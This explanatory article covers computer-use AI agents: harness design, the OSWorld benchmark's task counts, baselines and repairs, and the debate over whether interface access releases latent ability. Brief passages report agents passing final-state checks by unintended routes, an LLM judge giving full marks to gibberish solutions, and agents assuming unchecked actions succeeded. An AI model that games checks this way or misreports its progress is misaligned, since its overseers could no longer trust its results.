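# Computer-Use Agents and Whether Access to the Interface Releases General Capability

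## How a computer-use agent works and how it is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by observing a computer's screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or similar actions. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that accepts images as well as text. Ordinary software called the harness captures the screen, sends the image to the model and performs the actions the model returns. The user types a request in plain language, and the agent carries it out through the graphical interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person would use.

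Companies began releasing computer-use agents in late 2024. One argument in the debate over general AI starts from the fact that much office work consists of operating software. On this view, language models already have most of an office worker's competence and lack only the means to act, so giving them a computer should let them use that competence. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what a model receives with the computer and on what the tests of these agents measure.

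### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a file on the desktop from "draft" to "final". The harness sends the model the request, a list of available actions and a screenshot of the desktop. The model writes some brief reasoning (the icon is at the upper left; selecting it and pressing F2 should make the name editable), then a left click at coordinates (84, 132) in a fixed format. The model produces only text and has no connection to the mouse, so the harness reads the action, moves the pointer and clicks. It waits perhaps half a second for the screen to update, then sends the model a new screenshot. The icon now appears highlighted, so the model issues the F2 key, then the new name, then Enter. A last screenshot shows "final" under the icon. The model replies in plain words with no further action, and the harness treats that as the end of the task.

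Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Computer use tool*, calls this cycle the agent loop. The harness usually caps the number of turns, and this cap is called the step budget. The full record of one attempt, including its screenshots, reasoning and actions, is called a trajectory.

Small details of the harness can affect how capable an agent appears. The model gives coordinates in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot it received. Large displays exceed the image sizes that models accept, so the harness must shrink the screenshot and then scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking. If the programmer forgets to scale the coordinates, clicks consistently land off target and the agent appears unable to aim.

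*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the most widely cited test of these agents, formally describes a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine is always in some state *s* from a set S. The agent receives an observation *o* and chooses an action *a* from a set A. A transition function T: S × A → S determines the machine's next state, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] scores the result. The process is "partially observable" because *o* leaves out most of *s*.

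### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest observation an agent can receive is a screenshot alone. It works with any program that draws on a screen, and it is closest to what a person sees. But the model must work out from pixels where, for example, the Save button is, a problem researchers call grounding.

Operating systems also maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of the controls on screen that screen-reading software uses to serve blind users. It gives each control's name, type, position and size, so the model doesn't have to find the controls in the pixels. But Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even after filtering and compressing it, they needed about 6,000 tokens to fit 90% of single observations. Some programs also support the tree poorly. In a hybrid method called Set-of-Marks,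 the harness draws numbered boxes around the controls in the screenshot, so the model can pick a box by number and the software supplies the coordinates. This helps little when the target is a point with no box of its own.

On web pages, an agent can also get information from the DOM, the page's internal structure of fields, links and buttons. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, the 2026 announcement of the tool's general release, introduced a browser tool that supplies this structure alongside the screenshot, so the agent can act on a particular field instead of a screen position.

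Actions vary just as much. In OSWorld the model writes short lines of Python that move the mouse and press keys, and it can put them inside a loop. Three special actions let it wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Anthropic's current toolset has 17 actions, including a zoom that returns part of the screen at full resolution. A model may also send several actions in one turn, such as clicking the search box, typing the query and taking a screenshot, which saves time and money. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends this for filling in forms but advises against it for exploring an unfamiliar program, because if the first click misses, the remaining actions go ahead on a screen the model has not checked. The harness is supposed to halt at the first failed action, but a click on the wrong button does not count as a failure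 because the click itself was carried out.

Many agents can also run code, which lets them do the renaming task with one typed command. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a model that operates computers with a mouse and keyboard and also by writing programs that control a browser. Two products that offer "computer use" may therefore work quite differently, and a score means little unless the reader knows which methods the agent could use.

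### A partial view and a short memory

A screenshot doesn't show windows hidden behind the front one, the contents of unopened files or background processes. A series of screenshots also misses whatever happens between them. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company's account of its first computer-use release, compares the result to a flipbook and says the model can miss short-lived notifications. A screenshot can also omit something visible on the screen. The operating system, rather than the browser, draws some dropdown menus, so a harness that captures only the browser's viewport sends the model an image without the open menu.

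The other restriction is memory, because between turns the model retains only what the harness sends it again, and all of that has to fit in a context window of fixed size. Anthropic calculates that each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens and that a 200,000-token window fills up in well under 100 screenshots. Harnesses therefore discard old screenshots. Xie and colleagues kept the three most recent observations and actions. In May 2026 Anthropic suggested a similar default for its models of the time, which was to keep the last three screenshots and replace older ones with a placeholder in batches of 25.

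The model then loses an invoice total that appeared on screen forty steps ago, unless it wrote the total down. Anthropic considers this loss acceptable for tasks of under about 50 actions. For longer tasks, it recommends having a model summarise the history before discarding it and copy the user's instructions word for word, because an agent that loses them drifts off the task.

Anthropic now advises developers using its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, to avoid deleting old screenshots, because each deletion invalidates the reasoning the model recorded after that screenshot. It recommends smaller images and summaries instead. Some of the forgetting in published studies of agents therefore comes from the harnesses used at the time.

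### From a separate skill to a built-in one

Anthropic made computer use available to outside developers on October 22, 2024. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, and said the model still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025 with Operator, a web agent for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model inside Operator, which combined the vision of the general model GPT-4o with reasoning improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on October 7, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model can navigate the web* (2025). Like OpenAI's, it was a separate model, tuned mainly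 for browsers.

During 2026, general models with built-in computer use replaced the separate computer-use models. OpenAI put computer use into GPT-5.4 in March, and Google put it into its main Flash model on June 24 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). By then people could hand whole jobs to general desktop agents that browse, manage files, write code and operate applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a harder successor to the 2024 benchmark, lists Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples.

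Anthropic and OpenAI both trained their models for computer use before release, so each launch changed the model as well as its access to the interface. None of these releases therefore isolates the effect of access.

### OSWorld and its human baseline

Most claims about how well agents use computers rest on OSWorld, a set of 369 Ubuntu tasks that Xie and colleagues collected from forums, tutorials and their own experience. The tasks use real programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail client and the GIMP image editor. Of these tasks, 268 require one application and 101 require coordinating several. Eight depend on Google Drive and often break during set-up, so the project's website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, allows testers to leave them out. Many reports therefore give the total as 361 tasks.

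Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset to a saved state. A script sets up the task, typically partway through some piece of work, with files in place and programs open. The agent then acts until it ends the task or reaches its step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. Afterwards, another script checks the result. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks whether any remain in the browser's cookie store. The original experiments used 134 such checking functions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that these scripts examine only the final state, so an agent can pass even if it reaches that state in an unintended way.

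Thirty of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because they ask for a feature that the program lacks, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, while the best result in the 2024 paper was 12.24%.

In the same paper, humans solved 72.36% of the tasks. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the particular programs before. Half of the tasks took them less than about 112 seconds. They solved 85% of the tasks that took under a minute but only 50% of those that took more than three minutes. The human score therefore reflects how newcomers do on mostly short tasks, though later accounts have sometimes inflated it. AgentWiki's *GPT-5 computer use*, for example, refers to a "human expert baseline". Someone who uses LibreOffice every working day would presumably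 do better than these students.

The benchmark also became less reliable over time, as websites changed their layouts, began requiring visitors to prove they were human, or removed features that tasks needed. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker failed agents because of the blank line between them. Another, which asked for a custom background in a code editor, was marked impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, published on July 28, 2025, by the group that maintains the benchmark, reports that about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 complaints about problems like these. Nearly all later scores refer to the repaired version.

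XLANG Lab's stated policy was to correct the checkers first and to reword a task only when necessary. But Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release changed most task instructions as well as the checking functions, and that another 10% of the instructions have changed since, which makes comparisons over time doubtful. XLANG Lab kept the original study's estimate of human performance, about 72%, which was based on students. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that GPT-5.4 had passed human performance with 75.0%, it was still using that estimate. More forgiving checkers and clearer wording would probably have raised the students' score too, but no one has measured by how much.

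A score also depends on the combination of model, harness and budget. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results table, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. The table records whether an agent used the accessibility tree, wrote code or took the best of several attempts.

### Why an attempt fails

If the test itself is not at fault, a failed attempt has three possible explanations: the agent lacked access to something it needed, it had the ability but didn't use it, or it lacked the ability. Much of the disagreement over computer use is about what share of failures each one explains.

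The invisible dropdown menu is a case of missing access. A clever model might guess that a menu had opened and navigate it with the arrow keys, but the direct fix is to the harness and requires no change to the model.

An agent has unused ability if a change of instructions is enough to make it succeed. OpenAI asked its Operator model to find a London concert hall with certain features on a booking site, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. When the prompt spelled out the hours and suggested looking in the filters section, it succeeded in 8 of 10. The model could evidently operate the filters already. However, ten attempts is a small sample, and the hint also gave the model information about the site, so part of the gain may have come from supplying an ability it lacked. A clearer example is checking results, which Claude can do whenever it is asked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes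 assumes an action succeeded without looking at the result, and offers developers a standard instruction that makes it take a screenshot and judge the outcome after every step.

There is strong early evidence that agents lacked some of the abilities they needed. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts from their 2024 experiments and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them. The model, GPT-4V, often wrote a detailed and correct plan in its code comments and then clicked in the wrong place. It also lacked basic knowledge of software. When asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, it tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. In 2025, OpenAI reported similar problems with Operator, which succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at a text-formatting task in an online editor. The company attributed this partly to interfaces that had rarely appeared in the model's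 training.

These three kinds of failure can look the same from outside. When a click misses a small checkbox, the harness may have shrunk a very large screen until the box was five pixels wide, so the model never received a usable picture of it. The model may have had a zoom action available and not used it. Or it may have had a sharp picture and still failed to work out the box's coordinates. The only way to tell these apart is to change the harness while keeping the model fixed, then change the instructions, and see which failures remain.

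Training makes it even harder to separate the skills a model already has from those it lacks. Anthropic says that teaching Claude to count pixels accurately was critical to its first computer-use release, which implies that the model lacked this skill. Yet the company trained it on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic concluded that computer use mainly lowers the barrier to applying cognitive skills that a model already has.

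## The case that access releases ability the models already have

Anthropic's account echoed an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made four months before Claude could use a computer. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that language models had far more ability than anyone was getting out of them. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He attributed recent progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for removing constraints that keep a model from using ability it already has. Such ability is latent, meaning that a new prompt, new tools or light training brings it out without the model having to learn it from scratch.

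### A worker without a computer

The simplest example of unhobbling comes from mathematics. Early language models had to answer hard problems immediately, like a person made to call out the first number that comes to mind. The same models did much better when users prompted them to write out their working first. Aschenbrenner estimates that this "chain-of-thought" prompting improved performance on mathematics and reasoning as much as using more than ten times the computing power would.

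He also cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a model to take actions as well as answer questions. The raw GPT-4 model scored 5%. The version OpenAI first released, which had further training to make it useful, scored 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) later raised the score to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, but the gain came from both training and tools, so we can't work out the effect of tools alone from these figures. A comparison on SWE-Bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, comes closer to isolating that effect. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 scored about 2% by itself and 14 to 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent, though he adds that he does not know how well Devin works in practice.

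By his reckoning the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled, and three changes would turn a chatbot into something like a colleague.

The first is onboarding. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or old messages and so is not much use yet. A model with a long enough context window could read all of this before starting. Context windows had already grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its window.

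The second change is more computation when the model answers. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes' thought, whereas a few million tokens would be months of work. To estimate the effect of that difference, he used a researcher's finding that, in the board game Hex, about 16 times more computation during play could make up for 10 times less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more computation when answering would be equivalent to very roughly 1,000 times more in training, or about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

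The third change is giving the model a computer, which Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most straightforward. He compares ChatGPT to a human in "an isolated box that you can text". He expected that models that understood images would soon be able to join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use the same applications as everyone else. He did not expect computer access alone to achieve much on long projects, where the agent would also need to think at length.

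With all three changes, a company could use what Aschenbrenner calls a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that would work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project. Using ordinary software also matters commercially, because a company could bring in such an agent as it would a new employee, without rebuilding its procedures as weaker AI systems require.

### The argument in steps

Aschenbrenner does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

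1. Models at or somewhat above GPT-4's level already have most of the knowledge and reasoning that remote office work requires.
2. They can't do the work because they lack the context of the job, can't think at length and can't operate a computer.
3. Developers can remove these obstacles with changes that are small beside the training the models have already had.
4. So once developers make these changes, the models will be able to do the work of a remote employee.

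This argument has a strong form, in which an unchanged model will do office work once it is connected to a computer, and a modest form, in which the model also needs light training and a good harness. Aschenbrenner holds the modest form, although his remark that developers will "simply enable models to use a computer" sounds like the strong one.

The original OSWorld experiments had already provided evidence against the strong form before the essay appeared. The models had a computer but no training in using it, and even the best agent performed far worse than the students. The way they failed was more consistent with the modest form, since a model that plans correctly but misses the button may need only a little help with aiming.

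The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, about which Aschenbrenner is ambivalent. In the main text he suggests that sustained work may need only "relatively small" algorithmic improvements, perhaps a little reinforcement learning to teach a model to plan and correct its errors. In a footnote he says that these skills will take "a new kind of training", because the internet contains very little of the reasoning people do over a month's work. These statements are compatible if the new training takes little time and compute. If it takes a lot of both, it is odd to say that the models already had the ability. He acknowledges that unhobbling might fall short and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

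### An early doubt and the reply

Some readers immediately doubted that the obstacles were so small. Context windows had already become very long, but this did not seem to have closed the gap between chatbot and agent. A model could take in an entire manual and lose track of its task a few steps later. These readers suspected that models lacked something like a working memory, in which case access to a computer would not help much. They also thought that Aschenbrenner's second change assumed what he needed to explain, since it is easy to let a model produce a million tokens but hard to keep them relevant to the task.

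In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released the same day as the essay, Dwarkesh Patel raised a related problem about data. Models can complete an encyclopedia article because they were trained on so many of them. Patel asked where equivalent training data would come from for understanding a Zoom call, or for working out from scattered Slack messages what project a team is working on.

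Aschenbrenner replied that the original training had already given models most of the ability they needed. He said that in learning to predict text, models acquire general representations of the world that carry over to new uses. They might lack just a few habits, such as stopping to say that something looks wrong, or drafting a plan and then criticising it. He pointed to the training from human feedback that had turned raw text predictors into chatbots, which human raters liked about as much as they would have liked a model 100 times larger. He thought robotics had progressed more slowly because it had no comparable ability to build on. He conceded that agents would not be trivial to build and guessed that the missing piece would take "between six months and three years".

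The part of this reply about reasoning held up well. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3 had shown that reinforcement learning could teach models to use much longer reasoning well, and at least one of the early doubters conceded the point. But a habit of checking its work doesn't by itself give a model experience of following a Zoom call. Aschenbrenner's answer to Patel therefore depends on how far general representations carry over to tasks like that, which experiments would have to settle.

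### The first evidence

The best early evidence came in 2024, when Claude moved quickly from using a calculator and a text editor to using other software. Anthropic kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, so it had not practised on live websites. It also retried tasks when it ran into obstacles. If using a computer were mainly a matter of knowing particular programs, a calculator would be poor preparation for a web browser. The quick transfer suggests that Claude already understood a good deal about software from text and images, and that training taught it to connect this knowledge to the mouse.

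The evidence is limited, however. Anthropic did not publish the amount of training, a breakdown of results by program or a comparison with the same model before training. It also reported a great deal of trial and error before the initial breakthrough, so the researchers did a lot of work even though the model needed little training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved generally in the same release. Anthropic reported a rise from 33.4% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and from 36.0% to 46.0% on simulated airline customer service. A stronger model would probably have handled a computer somewhat better even without training on computer use.

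Anthropic made its statement that computer use mainly lets a model apply its existing cognitive skills when explaining why the release was safe. It supported the statement with tests of whether computer use increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the model stayed at the same safety level. OpenAI similarly reported that the model in Operator showed no added danger over GPT-4o in tests of autonomous replication and biological risk. Both results suggest that learning to operate a screen adds little dangerous capability, but they are weak evidence about whether the models already had the competence of an office worker.

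Claude's first OSWorld score using screenshots alone was 14.9%, nearly double the 7.8% of the next-best system of that kind. But an agent that declared every task impossible would do at least as well as that second system. Claude's lead over the best agent in the original experiments, which scored 12% and could read the accessibility tree, was less than three points. A more telling result is that the same Claude model's score rose by almost half, to 22.0%, when Anthropic allowed it more steps. OpenAI likewise found that its model, which scored 38.1% three months later, did better with more steps.

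*Claude Controls Computers* explains that the release gave Claude a text editor and a command line along with a mouse and keyboard, so it could write a Python script, run it and store the results in a spreadsheet. Claude was already a capable programmer, so it needed only a command line to use that ability, and no one had to teach it to aim a cursor.

A later paper, *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), makes a more direct case for light training. It describes PC Agent-E, a model trained on only 312 examples. Its developers recorded people carrying out tasks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose alternative actions along the way. Training on the recordings and these alternatives together raised the score to about 2.4 times the starting model's, which was also higher than Claude's. Training on the human recordings alone, or on Claude's own attempts, worked much less well. The developers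 concluded that a small number of good examples can "elicit" complex computer-use ability.

Few results fit the modest form of the claim better, though the number 312 understates the training involved a little. The alternative actions came from a model that Anthropic had already trained to use computers, so the examples passed on some of the benefit of that earlier and presumably much larger effort. The result shows that one model can pass the skill to another with little training data. It is less clear how much a model would need to learn the skill without such a teacher.

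### Whether light training teaches or releases

It is also hard to tell when training brings out an ability and when it creates one. In the May 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel discussed this with Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, describing a Tsinghua University study that compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Given enough attempts, the models could solve the problems as well before the training as after it. That evidence suggests the training taught them nothing new and only made the right answer more likely to come first.

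Douglas doubted that the finding would generalise, because the study probably used little computation for the reinforcement learning. He thinks the amount of computation used in training is a decent proxy for how much new knowledge or capability it adds. He also said that when language models are trained, their scores typically rise quickly at the start, sometimes after a single example, as the model learns to format its answers and back out of dead ends. He thinks that after this the model is probably learning in the ordinary sense.

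If an ability was latent, one would expect light training to produce an early jump in performance. A long climb that takes more and more computation looks like learning, even if it ends at the same score. In computer use, as Bricken pointed out, so many actions are possible at each step that an agent that finds the right one only occasionally is of little use. An ability that shows up once in a hundred attempts may therefore be latent in the Tsinghua sense but almost useless to an employer.

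### Computer use as the next coding

Laboratory staff continued to expect computer use to improve quickly, often by analogy with programming. Patel asked Douglas and Bricken why anyone should think capable computer-use agents were months away, when the field might be where language modelling was in 2007, with the right idea but still years from the techniques it needed. Douglas saw nothing "fundamentally different" between computer use and software engineering. He said models could already take in a screen as tokens, locate objects in an image and reason about difficult concepts. The one real difference, in his view, was feedback. Success in programming is easy to reward because tests can check the program, but a similar check is somewhat harder to set up for work done through a screen.

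By this account, computer use lagged because the laboratories had put less effort into it than into coding, which was more valuable and more tractable. Douglas added that AI researchers prefer to work on the kinds of intelligence they admire in themselves, such as skill at competition mathematics. The explanation is plausible but convenient, since Douglas admitted in the same conversation that he had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by then. He called the shortfall a temporary lapse.

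He predicted that within a year an agent would be able to apply three successive effects in Photoshop and book flights. He was more cautious about taxes. An agent would be able to click through the tax software, he said, but he did not expect anyone to trust it highly with the whole job unless somebody at a laboratory cared enough to train it for that, which might take one person a month. Patel objected that this meant agents would not generalise beyond their training. Bricken disagreed and thought that an agent could manage taxes if it had a memory system and access to the necessary accounts. The exchange complicates the comparison with coding. If each kind of office work needs its own month of training, agents may well learn them all, but access to a computer alone would not have released the ability.

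In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why companies were building practice environments to teach models Slack and other everyday programs (*Dario Amodei*). Amodei answered that the purpose was never to cover every skill. He said that GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of fiction, generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to handle tasks that nobody had prepared it for. He expected that as reinforcement learning tasks became more varied, models would generalise better in the same way.

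Amodei still treated computer access as central. Asked when an AI could replace Patel's video editor, he described a model with "general control of a computer screen" that would study past episodes, read what viewers had written, question the staff and then do the editing. He named unreliable computer use as one of the things holding back deployment, even though OSWorld scores had by then reached 65 to 70%. He and Aschenbrenner both expect capable agents soon, but Amodei expects large and varied training to produce skills that transfer, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a few added habits to release ability the model already had. Only Aschenbrenner's view supports the claim that models had the ability before they were given access to a computer.

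### What the access view predicts

If the modest form is right, a small amount of training on computer tasks should produce most of the improvement. If a developer has to keep expanding the training to keep scores rising, the training is probably teaching the model something it did not know.

An agent with general competence should also perform nearly as well on software that was absent from its training, just as a person who knows one spreadsheet program can find their way around another. Claude's progress from a calculator to other programs fits this prediction, but Operator's trouble with an unfamiliar text editor does not.

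On this view, the harness accounts for much of what holds a model back, so clearer screenshots, a larger step budget and better memory handling should all raise an unchanged model's scores substantially. Claude's rise from 14.9% to 22.0% with extra steps is an early example, though extra steps give any agent, clumsy or competent, more chances to stumble on the right menu.

The most revealing prediction of this view is that agents' remaining failures will occur mainly at the interface, such as clicking beside a button or missing a notification. The same model should then succeed when it receives the same information as text and can act through commands. If agents instead see the screen correctly and click accurately but still forget a requirement or fail to notice that they have damaged the file, the problem is the model's ability rather than its access, as opponents of this view expect.

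## The case that deeper deficits remain once access is given

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from work that doesn't involve a screen. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his podcast. He asked them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and co-write essays passage by passage. Both the input and the output of these tasks are text, so the models had all the access they needed, but he still rated the models five out of ten. His friend Andy Matuschak tried examples, retrieval and fine-tuning to get models to write good flashcards, but never got cards he was happy with.

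Patel thinks the problem is that models don't learn on the job. After he had rejected and rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model would start to make good suggestions, but when the session ended it lost everything it had picked up. He compares leaving written instructions for the next session to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving notes to the next one. A defender of the access view could reply that this is only Aschenbrenner's onboarding problem, which a longer memory would solve. Patel doubts that a text summary can hold what a human editor absorbs in six months. His rating is one man's opinion of the models of mid-2025, but it is unusual in this debate because it comes from a setting where missing access can't be the explanation.

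### Why screen work should be slower to learn than code

Sholto Douglas had told Patel that the main difference between computer use and coding was that computer use was harder to reward. Patel thought the difference was larger and gave three reasons.

Patel's first reason is slow feedback. An agent may need to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images over that time is more expensive than processing the same amount of text. The second is a shortage of data. Language models learned from the internet, but nobody has a comparable collection of records showing what people saw and clicked while working at computers. Patel borrows a comparison from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work: a developer with only the text available in 1980 could not have trained GPT-4, however much computing power they had. His last reason is that ideas which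 sound simple take a long time to get working. Training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1.

He admits that the data problem might be mild. Models may already have learned from text how interfaces fit together, and a model that programs well could build millions of toy interfaces to practise on. He had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data. PC Agent-E is limited evidence that they have, since it used only 312 examples but relied on an already trained teacher.

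In OpenAI's early years, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who later led AI at Tesla, worked on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. It clicked and typed more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. In Patel's October 2025 interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says he now thinks the project came far too early, because the network lacked the representations that language-model training supplies.

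Aschenbrenner could accept that, since he also holds that the ability comes from the original training. But Karpathy thought that even agents built on a language model still lacked intelligence, could not handle images and sound well enough, could not remember what people told them and "can't do computer use". He also explained that code had come first because it is text and programmers already have tools that show exactly what an agent changed. Slides are graphics arranged in space, and no standard tool shows the difference between two versions of a slide.

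### Knowing the answer without acting on it

Another argument starts from cases where a model fails despite plainly having the relevant knowledge. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, forecasters who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, discussed one with Patel in April 2025. Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red, which has many walkthroughs online, and got stuck for two days in a cave called Mount Moon. It could probably have given decent directions to a person who asked how to get out.

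Matthew Barnett had the same experience with office chores. In a 2025 conversation with Erdil, he described OpenAI's Operator reading the same content over and over, or stopping at a landing page, perhaps because the button to continue did not say "next". He thought a language model would have given a reasonable answer if he had asked it how to reach the next page.

Both sides can cite these cases as evidence. Patel suggested that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, which is close to a definition of latent capability. Erdil replied, "Yeah, but is that easy?" He thought that carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change is a separate skill, which had improved far more slowly than mathematics. Over five years, models had gone from worse than nearly any human programmer to among the best in competitions, but he thought their competence at simple practical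 tasks had improved only modestly.

In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) offers an evolutionary explanation for an old observation in AI, that formal reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard. Evolution has had a very long time to improve the abilities that every animal needs. It must have done so by improving the brain's design and learning methods rather than by specifying each connection, because the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. Erdil estimates that current AI systems use at least as much computation as a human brain does while a person grows up, and far more data, so where people still do better, they must have better algorithms. Because nearly everyone has these old abilities to a similar degree, people wrongly assume they are easy.

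This supports scepticism about computer use less than it may seem to. The essay does not discuss computer use, and it puts software engineering and much of senior management among the work that AI should take over early. Using a spreadsheet is too recent a skill for evolution to have shaped. The theory applies only if steady, adaptable pursuit of a goal counts as an ancient skill, as Erdil treats it in the conversation with Barnett. The paradox itself is also in dispute. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Arvind Narayanan considers it neither true nor useful, and more a reflection of what AI researchers value than a fact. Even if the theory is wrong, the behaviour of Claude and Operator still needs an explanation.

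### Misreading the screen, missing mistakes and losing the thread

Sceptics often combine three complaints that call for different remedies: agents misperceive screens, can't notice and undo their mistakes, and lose track of long tasks.

Access gives a model the pixels, but the model must still work out that an arrow means "next", that a greyed-out button won't respond, or which of two windows will receive its typing. A better harness can sharpen the image without helping the model interpret it. Training should help a great deal. A program that draws a practice interface can record where it puts each control and mark every click right or wrong without a two-hour wait. Patel's toy interfaces would suit this well. This is the weakest part of the sceptics' case, but they can concede that clicking will become nearly perfect and still argue that deeper deficits remain.

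To recover from a mistake, an agent has to predict what the screen should show, notice that it shows something else, work out which action was responsible and get back to a sound state. A screenshot after every action gives it the chance to notice. But a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks like any other figure, and by the time the total comes out wrong, the cause may be thirty steps back. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models can't plan properly because they lack a "world model", an internal means of predicting what an action will do, which more screenshots would not provide.

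Reinforcement learning might teach recovery, but Karpathy thinks it a crude instrument. In its simplest form, the change it makes to the model after one attempt is proportional to

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step *t* after observing oₜ, and R is the score for the whole attempt. Every step gets the same R, so if an agent made three mistakes and then finished the task, training makes the mistakes more likely along with the steps that corrected them. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The noise should average out over many attempts, since mistakes are presumably more common in failures, but long attempts at a screen are expensive to run.

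The obvious alternative is to score each step, often with another language model as the judge. Karpathy described a training run on mathematics in which the scores suddenly jumped to perfect because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". On a computer, ordinary software can check some intermediate results without a judge, such as whether a file exists, but someone still has to write those checks for each kind of task.

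Unreliability is the main complaint of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and it matters more in long tasks because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99.9% per step, and it finishes the 500-step task about 61% of the time, even though it is no better at using the interface.

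An agent can also lose track of a task without making an error of that kind. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the session summary left out the reason for it. A larger context window postpones this problem, but neither it nor a notes file helps the model identify which details will matter later. Training on long tasks could reward an agent for keeping the right notes, but this kind of training has the slowest feedback. Patel thinks the full solution is a model that keeps learning as it works, and he saw no obvious way to add that ability to current models.

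### Who has changed their mind

Karpathy has changed his mind, at least about programming. In October 2025 he expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. The following February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and he credited higher quality, tenacity and "long-term coherence". The Decoder quotes him on agents crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence". By March he had stopped typing code himself, as Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*.

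So Karpathy gave up much of his doubt about whether agents could sustain long coding tasks. These remarks aren't about using a mouse and screen, and they don't affect his point about slides.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, could find no progress on the supposed blockers, such as continual learning and world models. He attributes the change to developers using more data, computation and reinforcement learning, which lowered the chance of error at each step until people could delegate long tasks. By the arithmetic above, a modest fall in that chance can quite suddenly make a nearly useless agent useful. This explanation counts against the sceptics who said that progress had to wait for a new kind of model. It counts almost as much against the access view, because coding agents already had a command line before December and improved through further training.

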